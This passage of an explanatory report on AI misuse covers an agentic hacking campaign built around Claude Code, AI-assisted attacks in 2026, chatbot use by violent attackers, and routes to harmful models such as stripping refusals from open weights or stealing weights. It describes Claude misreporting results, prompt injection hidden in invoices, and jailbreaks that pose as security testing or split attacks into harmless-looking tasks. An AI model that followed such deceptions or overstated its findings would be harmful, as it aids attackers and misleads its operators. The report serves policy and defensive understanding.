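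The hackers built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so that it could run attacks with little supervision. A person first chose the target. The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and their software split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude mapped the target's systems, found weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. A person then decided whether to go ahead. Once inside, Claude tried stolen passwords, copied databases and sorted the contents by their intelligence value.

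Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work in the campaign. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. But people still made the most important decisions, such as whom to attack and what to steal. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a critical discovery.

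The campaign is good evidence that AI can save skilled attackers a lot of work. It is weaker evidence that AI makes unskilled people dangerous, because this group had money and could build its own attack software. Most of the hacking tools it used were freely available, though. Nobody outside the group knows how many of the same organisations it could have broken into without Claude. The evidence comes only from Anthropic, and the company's conclusion that defenders should use more AI suits its business.

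### How the method spread in 2026

By September 2026, attackers with far fewer resources were working in the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, found the method among every class of attacker the company had investigated, including lone criminals. One politically motivated hacker used stolen access to AI services to run a campaign against several victims. CyberScoop's coverage of the report also highlights a group of Chinese undergraduates who ran an "exploit foundry" to produce code that takes advantage of software flaws.

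Anthropic linked one of the larger operations to Russian state espionage. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took a particular interest in military drones. Security software normally slows hackers down, because once it recognises a malicious program they have to write a new one. These hackers had AI agents check whether the program had been recognised and, if so, rebuild it until the security software no longer recognised it. They also broke into companies that run hotel wifi to infect the devices of guests they wanted to spy on.

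Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside. Another broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate collected login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

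Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it warns that they aren't typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined a broader sample of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% of these users wanted help building tools such as malware, while only 6.5% used AI to move from machine to machine inside a network they had already entered.

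Guru and colleagues rated 33% of users as medium risk or higher in the first half of the period and 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also picked accounts with enough detail to analyse, which may have favoured serious attackers. Their score measures how worrying the use of AI was, not whether an attack succeeded.

In July 2026, a free program called ARTEX made this kind of attack available to many more people. It uses AI for penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its own systems and report the weaknesses. Malicious actors were misusing it within weeks. On 8 October, ARTEX disappeared from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, but copies kept spreading. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) mentions a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet between June and late November. About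 90% of them first appeared after 8 October. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count doesn't show how many attackers used ARTEX.

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. It attributed the rise largely to ARTEX and similar programs, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Attackers reportedly used ARTEX to break into the European Commission in October.

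The increase in Japan looks even sharper. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose from fewer than seven to about 52. AI is the suspected cause of many of these breaches, but nobody has established how many. Reports can also outnumber break-ins, because one break-in at a software supplier can lead dozens of its customers to file their own.

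The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, describes AI-assisted campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. A presidential order tells US agencies to call AI "super intelligence", so the term doesn't mean that the hackers have a superhuman system. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) notes that the FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools but gave no number.

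The February assessment now looks too cautious. AI agents can carry out long stretches of a real attack, although people still pick the targets and supervise. Their abilities are improving quickly. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models have solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, even though the testers had planted no flaw in it. Criminals may not have access to models that good. Up to August, Anthropic had found no malicious hacking with its most capable models.

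### Propaganda and surveillance

Hostile states also use AI for propaganda and surveillance, but there is less public evidence about this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that in experiments, AI-generated material can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written material. It also found real-world cases of manipulation, but no widespread use. The users described in Anthropic's September report included state propaganda institutions and companies that sell spyware, and some cases involved systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. A government that ran its own model for these purposes would not appear in any AI company's report.

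### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) reports that the FBI held North Korea responsible. That is about seven times the AI-linked losses that people reported to the FBI in all of 2025, so it matters a lot whether the theft counts as AI-enabled.

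Binance's investigation, which Futurism reported in November, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that only the hijacked tool was new. It belonged to Binance, and the other steps needed no AI.

Segal is probably right about what was new, but that doesn't show how much AI mattered. The tool only saved the hackers time if they could have reached the money by another route, but if it was their only way through Binance's defences, the theft depended on AI, even though they didn't have to supply it themselves.

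Attackers can exploit the AI that a victim has installed, a risk that people who worry about misuse may overlook because they tend to imagine a criminal asking a chatbot for help. An AI office assistant that reads incoming invoices and can make payments is an obvious target, because an attacker can hide instructions to it in an invoice. In its December announcement, the FBI warns companies about this trick and advises them to require human approval before any system that reads outside material can make a payment or change a record.

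### Faster and cheaper, but not new

Officials say AI has not given hackers new kinds of attack. The NCSC found that the attacks it had seen exploited no new weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all of them. It also said that defenders can easily spot the AI tools' activity, though future tools may be stealthier. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient but not to change their goals much.

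There is also some evidence that attacks have not kept pace with the discovery of software flaws. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that at the beginning of November, companies were finding far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) cites figures from the security firm VulnCheck showing that the number of flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributed most of the surge to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

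That percentage offers limited reassurance, because the number of exploited flaws grows with the total even when the percentage stays constant. In round figures, 1.4% of 50,000 flaws is 700, and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400, so attackers may have exploited twice as many flaws as the year before. The percentage does show that attackers ignore nearly all of the flaws AI finds, so defenders who can't repair everything can start with the few that attackers use. But it doesn't measure how many victims each flaw affects, and a single flaw in a popular program can expose thousands of companies.

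Although these attacks are not new in kind, they can do more harm because AI makes it easy to attempt many of them. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years but that an attacker can now find in minutes.

### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

AI is also helping defenders find and repair flaws faster. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Developers can also search their own code before they release it and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them.

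A software repair protects only the people who install it, and its release gives attackers a clue about where the flaw was. Suppose a company publishes a repair on Monday, and a hospital installs it on Friday after checking that it won't interfere with the scanners. The hospital is safe if hackers need a week to work out an attack from the repair, but if AI cuts that to a day, it is exposed from Tuesday to Friday. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that the NCSC has told organisations to expect a surge of urgent updates, which will be hardest on those with few technical staff.

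Automated defence could shorten the delay. Futurescot describes the NCSC's vision of "red" agents that search a network for weaknesses and "blue" agents that detect and contain intruders in real time. But David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, thinks such systems are not yet mature enough to rely on, so he expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Mistakes also do more harm to defenders. An attacker whose agent makes an error loses a few minutes and can try again, whereas a defender's agent that wrongly flags a nurse as an intruder may lock her out of her patients' records.

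CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reports on an open letter with more than 100 signatories, which warned that hospitals and companies had little time to prepare. Some of the people raising the alarm sell AI, but the NCSC does not, and its view of the near term is much the same. In the longer term, a company that uses AI to fix its flaws before attackers find them could end up safer than it was before AI, while one that depends on old software that nobody updates will almost certainly be worse off.

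### Violent attackers who consulted chatbots

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before the vehicle exploded. The explosion caused minor injuries to seven other people. He left notes about what he saw as the country's decline. Las Vegas police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition. Sheriff Kevin McMahill said it was the first case he knew of in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build such a device.

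OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given Livelsberger only already public information, along with warnings against illegal activity. He had served for years in the special forces and made his bomb from commonly available goods, so he probably needed little help. If OpenAI's account is right, ChatGPT added little to what he could have done without it.

In May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus killed himself and injured four people with a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The FBI called the attack terrorism. Bartkus had argued that it is wrong to bring people into the world without their consent. According to the federal complaint against Daniel Park, an alleged accomplice who died in custody soon after his arrest, Bartkus had used an AI chat program to research explosives. The complaint also alleges that Park supplied about 270 pounds of a bomb ingredient and that the two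 men experimented together at Bartkus's home. The chatbot may have helped Bartkus, but having a partner who supplied the material probably mattered more.

Prosecutors charged a student, Phoenix Ikner, with killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. A year later, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had advised Ikner about guns and when and where he would find the most people. OpenAI denied responsibility and said the chatbot had given factual answers that were widely available. A safeguard that blocks requests for weapons expertise would not catch a question about when a building is busy, since ordinary students ask that too.

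In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI then disclosed that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June because of violent content. It had considered telling the police but had seen no sign of a credible and imminent plan. In its disclosure, OpenAI did not describe ChatGPT helping with the attack.

Only the Las Vegas and Palm Springs attacks had an evident political or ideological motive, and it isn't clear that a chatbot gave either attacker anything he couldn't have got elsewhere. Chatbots are now so common that some attackers will have used one whether or not they needed it, just as earlier attackers used search engines. So a chat history on a killer's phone doesn't show that he would have failed without the chatbot.

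Nobody can count how many people a chatbot's refusal has deterred or how many a patient, agreeable chatbot has encouraged. Such encouragement would materially contribute to an attack, but tests of technical uplift would not detect it.

### What the record leaves out

The public learned about the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account because OpenAI had already spotted it and later disclosed the ban. Much of the evidence about misuse depends on companies detecting and disclosing it, and each company can see only its own users. Anthropic's reports cover only people it caught misusing Claude. Claude is prominent in the evidence because Anthropic publishes detailed reports, so its prominence doesn't show that criminals prefer it. No AI company monitors the open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

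The most successful attackers are the least likely to appear in the statistics. A spy who reads a minister's email unnoticed for three years isn't counted until someone finds him. This may partly explain why the NCSC has observed that AI attacks are noisy, since investigators are more likely to miss quiet ones.

Other errors make AI look more important than it is. People use "AI-enabled" both for attacks in which a chatbot corrected the spelling in one email and for those in which an agent carried out most of the break-in. They also use it when the only AI belonged to the victim, as perhaps at Binance. Security companies can sell more products if the threat sounds new, and blaming AI is less embarrassing for a victim than admitting that it forgot to install an update. Investigators can also make honest mistakes. The FBI lists very fast activity as a sign of AI, but hackers were using fast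 automated scripts long before chatbots existed.

Anthropic tries to deal with this in its September report by estimating how much speed, scale and depth AI added to an attack. These can only be estimates, because nobody can rerun a real theft without the AI. Total fraud losses and total breaches can be counted without anyone recognising AI. But a rise in either could have many causes, so the totals alone can't show how much of it is due to AI.

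## Could malicious actors build harmful AI systems of their own?

Malicious actors can build harmful AI systems by altering models that others have trained, but only some states and large companies can train a leading model from scratch. A group with less money can retrain an open-weight model, pay for a criminal service, or train a small model for a narrow purpose. It could also try to steal the weights of a closed model, which requires highly skilled hackers or help from an employee.

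| Route | Who could take it | What it takes | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model from scratch | Some states and large companies | Hundreds of millions of dollars, tens of thousands of chips, hundreds of specialists | Scarce chips and staff, and the difficulty of hiding them |
| Adapting an open-weight model | One good programmer, or anyone with more resources | A little rented computing, or millions of dollars for a serious effort | The limits of the model itself |
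| Stealing a closed model's weights | Intelligence services, insiders, perhaps the best criminal hackers | A way into the developer's systems, then machines to run the model | The developer's security |
| Buying a criminal service | Almost anyone | A subscription | Dishonest sellers, and suppliers who can cut them off |
| Training a small specialised model | A team like a university research group | Tens of thousands to millions of dollars | Good data and knowledge of the field |

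### Training a leading model from scratch

A common rule of thumb gives the amount of arithmetic it takes to train a language model:

*operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens (the fragments of words in the training text), so training it took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta reported that this took about 31 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, the training would cost about $77 million.

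Meta had up to 16,000 of these chips working at once and could finish in about three months. A criminal gang that rented 100 of them would need 35 years.

Llama 3.1 is also long out of date, and leading models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, with chips and staff as the main expenses. A malicious group may find it harder to get the staff than the chips. Meta's paper on the Llama 3 models lists more than 500 contributors. People with the necessary skills are scarce and very well paid, and a terrorist group would have to trust every recruit not to call the police.

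Developing a model like DeepSeek's V3 takes more money and people than its reported training cost suggests. The Chinese company put the cost of the final training run for V3, released in December 2024, at only $5.6 million, but that figure left out salaries, earlier research and failed experiments, and DeepSeek's paper lists about 200 people. In an OpenAI study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing. They assumed that even this attacker could not train a model as good as OpenAI's own gpt-oss from scratch, but could retrain a downloaded copy. That is an assumption rather than a finding, but it seems about right for 2025.

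The cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls as chips and methods improve. Suppose a model costs $500 million to train today, and the cost of matching it halves every year. Six years later it would cost about $8 million, which a rich criminal group could afford. The best models would be more capable by then, which helps against hacking, because defenders would have much better AI than the criminals. It helps less against biological weapons, because a defender's newer model doesn't make a virus less deadly.

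Even a large state can run short of computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI data centres. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. They concluded that the site had the computing power of about 81,000 H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much.

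American export controls are a large part of the reason, because they keep the best foreign chips out of China and hold back Huawei's own. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Huawei to produce only about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

These limits slow China down but don't stop it. If the Huawei site worked as efficiently as Meta's chips did, it could repeat the training of Llama 3.1 in about 16 days. That site is also only one data centre, and Chinese companies don't rely only on Huawei. The White House has accused Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, of using banned Nvidia chips (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

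The limits are much more serious for a smaller state. The $6.3 billion that North Korea allegedly stole from Binance would pay for several training runs, but the country would still need tens of thousands of chips that nobody may legally sell it, a lot of electricity, and experienced staff. The project would also be hard to hide, since Cottier and Bye could study Huawei's site by examining its cooling towers. To rent the chips instead, the country would have to ask a cloud company for thousands of them for months, an unusual request from a new customer.

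The fear that terrorists will train their own frontier model is not realistic for now. The actors who could train one are mostly governments and companies that already have advanced models or could buy access to them, and fear of those actors is more justified.

### Adapting a model that anyone can download

The extremists' programmer avoids nearly all of this expense because the developer of her open-weight model has already paid it. Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. When Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss to stop refusing, it refused almost nothing and kept its other abilities.

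Malicious actors may not need to build their own AI systems. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that British and American government institutes ran on a Moonshot model shortly before its weights were released. The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to break into simulated networks.

The largest open models are too big to run on a laptop. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up one byte, the weights fill 2,800 gigabytes. An H100 GPU holds 80 gigabytes, so the programmer would need at least 35 of them, which would cost about $90 an hour at the assumed rental price. Compression would reduce this, and smaller models need far less. A criminal gang could easily afford it, but a lone teenager might have to use a weaker model.

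What she can do then depends on how good the best downloadable models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models' scores on an index of general ability. For each major open-weight model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as well and counted the days between the two releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in early December, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind. Several earlier flagship models were two to six months behind.

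Suppose a closed model released on 1 January is the first that can break into a typical hospital's network without human help. Anyone could download an open-weight model with the same ability from early March if open-weight models are two months behind, or from early July if they are six months behind. Malicious actors may need a few more weeks to adapt the model. Until then, they can use this ability only by getting past the closed model's safeguards.

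A hospital that installs urgent software fixes within a month has time to prepare in either case, while one that updates its software every two years doesn't. The extra four months matter to the hospitals in between, and only for new AI abilities. For years, fraudsters have had access to open-weight models that can write friendly, fluent scam messages.

The lag in Raschka's comparison grows each day that passes without a better open-weight model. By 3 December, 29 such days had increased Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag from 64 days to 93. Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model, scored 368 on the index and Kimi scored 337. An open-weight model took 64 days to reach 337, but nobody knows yet how long one will take to reach 368. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability three months before release and lets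 defenders use the model at once, the defenders gain those three months in addition to the lag.

General ability is only a rough guide to hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports tests of two open-weight models from 2026. The better one, GLM-5.2, was four months behind the frontier on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on a long simulated attack against a company. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar gap for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

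The joint British and American tests show how much difference a few months can make. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 completed 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also gave Kimi K3 41 tasks that involved turning known flaws in a web browser's software into working attacks. It never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in 20 of the tasks. But Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the simulated attack in one of ten tries, so it can take over a small, badly defended network if somebody gives it a way in.

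OpenAI concluded by 1 September 2026 that its Astra model had crossed the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. If open-weight models are still four to seven months behind, one with the same ability might appear between January and April 2027. This estimate is crude because AISI measures the gap from a model's release, which may come later than a conclusion like OpenAI's. AISI also warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. The gap could also widen. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, partly because of a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a better model's answers).

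The lag doesn't measure price either. One run of AISI's long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight. DeepSeek's model completed less of the attack, but an attacker with thousands of possible victims may prefer 70 attempts with it to one with Claude for about the same price.

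### Can developers make open models safer?

If anyone can remove a model's refusals, its developer can try to keep it from learning dangerous material at all. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing security-related data from two stages of its training while keeping ordinary programming tasks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the company's test of the result, in which the model received the source code of a real program with a recently disclosed flaw, along with a short hint, and had to take control of the program. The released version solved 81% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the security data included and 33.3% for Kimi K3.

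The removal worked to some extent, since the model failed twice as many tasks as it would have otherwise. But the success rate had risen by 57 points from Kimi K3 to the uncut version, and the cuts reversed fewer than ten of those points. Maier notes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, and that the ability came with broad programming data. This makes the ability hard to remove, because a model that understands how programs work already understands much of how they break.

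Moonshot's comparison also doesn't show how hard it would be to restore the missing skill. A malicious actor could fine-tune the model on the kind of material the company removed, and may need little of it to recover ten points.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data could keep a model from learning dangerous biology. They trained several small language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. The filter checked for suspicious words and, in one version, passed part of the flagged text to a second program that judged whether it was about dangerous biology. The stricter version, which lacked this second check, removed between 8% and 9% of the documents. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on questions about biology related to weapons, and just as well on other subjects.

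O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted the attack for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. That is an impressive improvement but still a low barrier, because the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think good training material would be harder to get than computing power. Experts had spent over $200,000 making the relatively harmless dataset and tests used in the study, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

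Filtering doesn't help much if the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer, and an AI agent that can search the web may find such a passage. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could have done the same search, so the model adds little. This is less reassuring for a difficult project than for a single question, since an agent may be much better than a novice at finding and combining many sources. None of the defences they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

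The models also had only 6.9 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the tests were multiple-choice questions about harmless facts. The results are good evidence that filtering makes knowledge harder to restore, but they can't show that it would stop someone from getting practical help from a model hundreds of times larger.

Newer methods may make it harder to restore dangerous knowledge removed from a model. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, filtering it out and also actively suppressing it during training. Restoring it took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone, although their model was small, with a billion parameters. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists filtering among the most durable defences available but recommends that developers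 not rely on it alone.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked two questions before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. The first was whether a malicious actor could fine-tune the model to reach the High threshold for biology or cyberattacks. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

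To find out, Wallace and colleagues acted as attackers, using OpenAI's own training methods and a large computing budget. They removed the model's refusals, then trained one copy to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking. The biology copy improved a lot, partly because it no longer refused. It still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model below the High threshold, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. The hacking copy hardly improved. It completed no attacks in simulated networks without hints, mostly because of general failings such as using time poorly and stopping too early. OpenAI answered no to both questions and published the weights.

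This is a better test than checking whether a model refuses harmful requests, because it examines what the model could do after retraining. But Wallace and colleagues didn't add back the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out, which a determined attacker might do. They also compared their retrained model with other open-weight models that hadn't been retrained in the same way, so they probably underestimated how dangerous the existing ones were. Their reassuring result applies only to one model from 2025. They warned that even small open-weight models might eventually reach the High threshold, and that a series of releases could reach it without any single one adding much.

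Their study also includes evidence that reducing the text on a subject, rather than removing it, may not keep a model from learning that subject. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biological sources in gpt-oss's training data, yet the model did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without that cut.

### Should developers release the weights at all?

Open-weight models have large benefits, and AISI, which studies their dangers for the British government, lists many of them. People can run these models on their own machines without sending private data to anyone, adapt them to unusual tasks, and keep using them after the developer stops supporting them. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

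Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that has built speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Another example is a model small enough to run on a phone, which farmers in East Africa use to diagnose disease in cassava leaves where there is no signal.

Releasing weights also helps smaller companies compete. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that Moonshot lacks the hardware to serve all its potential customers, so it gains influence when other companies run its models for them. Customers get lower prices and more suppliers.

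Openness may also protect people from some malicious actors. If only three companies had capable models, those companies, or a government that controlled them, could decide who used AI and for what. People who fear an oppressive government more than a terrorist have good reason to want copies of the models that it can't control. In a related argument, *Position* (2026) says that AI safety researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors, because a method that filters virology out of a model's training data can also filter out information about a massacre that a government wants people to forget.

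Defenders use open-weight models too. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot argues that its models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention. That is true, but a closed model can usually do the same work months earlier. The argument is strongest for organisations, such as hospitals or defence ministries, that can't send their code to an outside company.

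The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that nobody can undo it. If criminals start to misuse an open-weight model, its developer can only publish a safer version, and the criminals will keep using the old one. Withholding models also works only if nearly every company does it. If five companies hold back, they only delay the misuse until a sixth publishes a model that is just as good.

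Moonshot says it doesn't want its open weights to extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability. This is a reasonable rule for a single company, and it lets defenders use a new ability before everybody can download it. But the limit rises each time a closed model improves, so Moonshot could eventually publish a model of any strength, provided somebody else had already sold access to a stronger one.

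The two sides disagree much less once they specify which models they mean. A model that diagnoses disease in cassava leaves doesn't need to be able to break into a power station, and withholding a model makes nobody much safer if ten others already online are at least as good. The hard cases are the few open-weight models that would be the first to give everyone a dangerous ability. The case for waiting is stronger for these models, because a six-month delay does little harm to most legitimate users and a mistaken release can't be undone.

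Supporters of openness can fairly ask who would decide how long to wait. The companies with the most expertise also profit when their rivals' free models are delayed. Outsiders would also have trouble checking a developer's claim that it had made its model safe. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data, so outsiders can't confirm what the developers filtered out.

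### Stealing a closed model

A malicious actor who steals the weights of a closed model doesn't have to wait for open-weight models to catch up. The developer has no more control over the stolen copy than it would over an open-weight model.

The best-known leaks of model weights did not involve hacking. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly online. In 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a model. Leading developers now guard their best weights far more closely, but some employees still need access to them.

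In a 2024 study, RAND researchers identified 38 ways to attack a developer's model weights, from bribing employees to breaking into the building. They concluded that the most capable states are the hardest attackers to stop, because they can combine several methods and keep trying for years. Most criminal gangs would find it easier to download a slightly less capable model.

The size of the weights makes them a little harder to steal. At 100 megabits a second, a 2,800-gigabyte file takes about two and a half days to copy, so a developer that limits how fast data can leave its network has some time to notice the theft. A thief who gets the whole file then needs the chips to run it, which a government could get easily and a rich gang could get with more difficulty.

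The value of a stolen model depends on what the thief already has. A state whose own companies are four months behind would gain four months. A state with no advanced AI industry would gain much more, because it might otherwise be unable to build such a model for many years. Either way, the thief gets only one version, which soon goes out of date, and would have to steal the next one to keep up.

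### What are criminal "dark" chatbots?

Criminals advertise chatbots with names like WormGPT and FraudGPT as AI without rules. Despite their names, most of these services seem to be ordinary models with a new label rather than rivals to ChatGPT that criminals built themselves.

The original WormGPT appeared in 2023. Its seller reportedly used GPT-J, an open-weight model that volunteer researchers had published two years earlier, and said he had trained it further on material about malware. GPT-J was already weak compared with ChatGPT at the time. The seller closed the service within a few months, after journalists wrote about it, but other people kept using the name. In 2025, the security company Cato Networks examined two later versions and found that one ran on Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's xAI, and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral.

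Zilong Lin and colleagues at Indiana University studied the wider market in *Malla* (2024). They found 212 malicious services built on language models and traced them to eight underlying models. Some sellers used open-weight models with few safeguards. Others passed their customers' requests on to a company such as OpenAI, worded to get around its rules. The sellers had done little of the work of building an AI model themselves.

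How a harmful AI service can be stopped depends on whether it resells a closed model or runs an open-weight one. When a service secretly runs on a closed model, the developer can find and shut down the accounts behind it, which stops the service until the seller finds new ones. If it runs on an open-weight model, the police have to find the seller or his machines. The NCSC named both sources when it explained the rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026.

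Customers of these services also take risks. Security researchers have suspected that several of the advertised chatbots were scams that delivered little or nothing, and buyers cannot easily report the fraud to the police. A seller who keeps records of what customers typed could blackmail them, or hand the records over if arrested.

These services can still cause harm. A fraudster who can't run an open-weight model himself, and whose accounts keep getting banned, can pay someone to deal with both problems. The services let more people misuse AI, but they don't add abilities that the underlying model lacks. A claim that criminals "have their own AI" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which model they use. If it is an old open-weight model, it is probably noticeably less capable than what an ordinary subscriber to a leading chatbot gets.

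### Small models for one purpose

Small models are affordable to train. The models in the *Deep Ignorance* study had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training each one took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, or 1/1,700 of the computation used for Llama 3.1. At the same efficiency and assumed rent, that would cost about $46,000. The gang with 100 rented chips would finish in eight days, compared with 35 years for Llama 3.1.

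A general chatbot of that size would be of little use to a criminal, who could download a better one for free. But a small model can be very good at a single task. Scientists train such models on genomes, proteins or chemical structures instead of ordinary text. The drug-discovery model that researchers repurposed to find poisons was one of these specialised models.

Developers of biological models have mostly relied on filtering the training data. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants, and the open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have since improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on the excluded genomes. Nobody has a version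 of Evo 2 trained on unfiltered data to compare it with, so it isn't clear how much protection the filtering gave.

Another approach is to confine the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training, then remove that part before publishing the model. The developer can still give the complete version to vetted scientists, such as vaccine researchers who have good reasons to work with viral data, but that version would need the same protection from theft as any other closed model.

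A malicious actor who took this route would need suitable data, the skill to train the model, and enough knowledge of biology or chemistry to tell useful answers from merely plausible ones. The model would produce only a design, which the actor would still have to make work in a laboratory. A lone novice is therefore unlikely to build such a model. A state weapons programme or a small group of trained scientists, like those who worked for Aum Shinrikyo, is much more likely to do so, and neither would need a large data centre that satellites could find.

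## Do AI experts share the public's fears?

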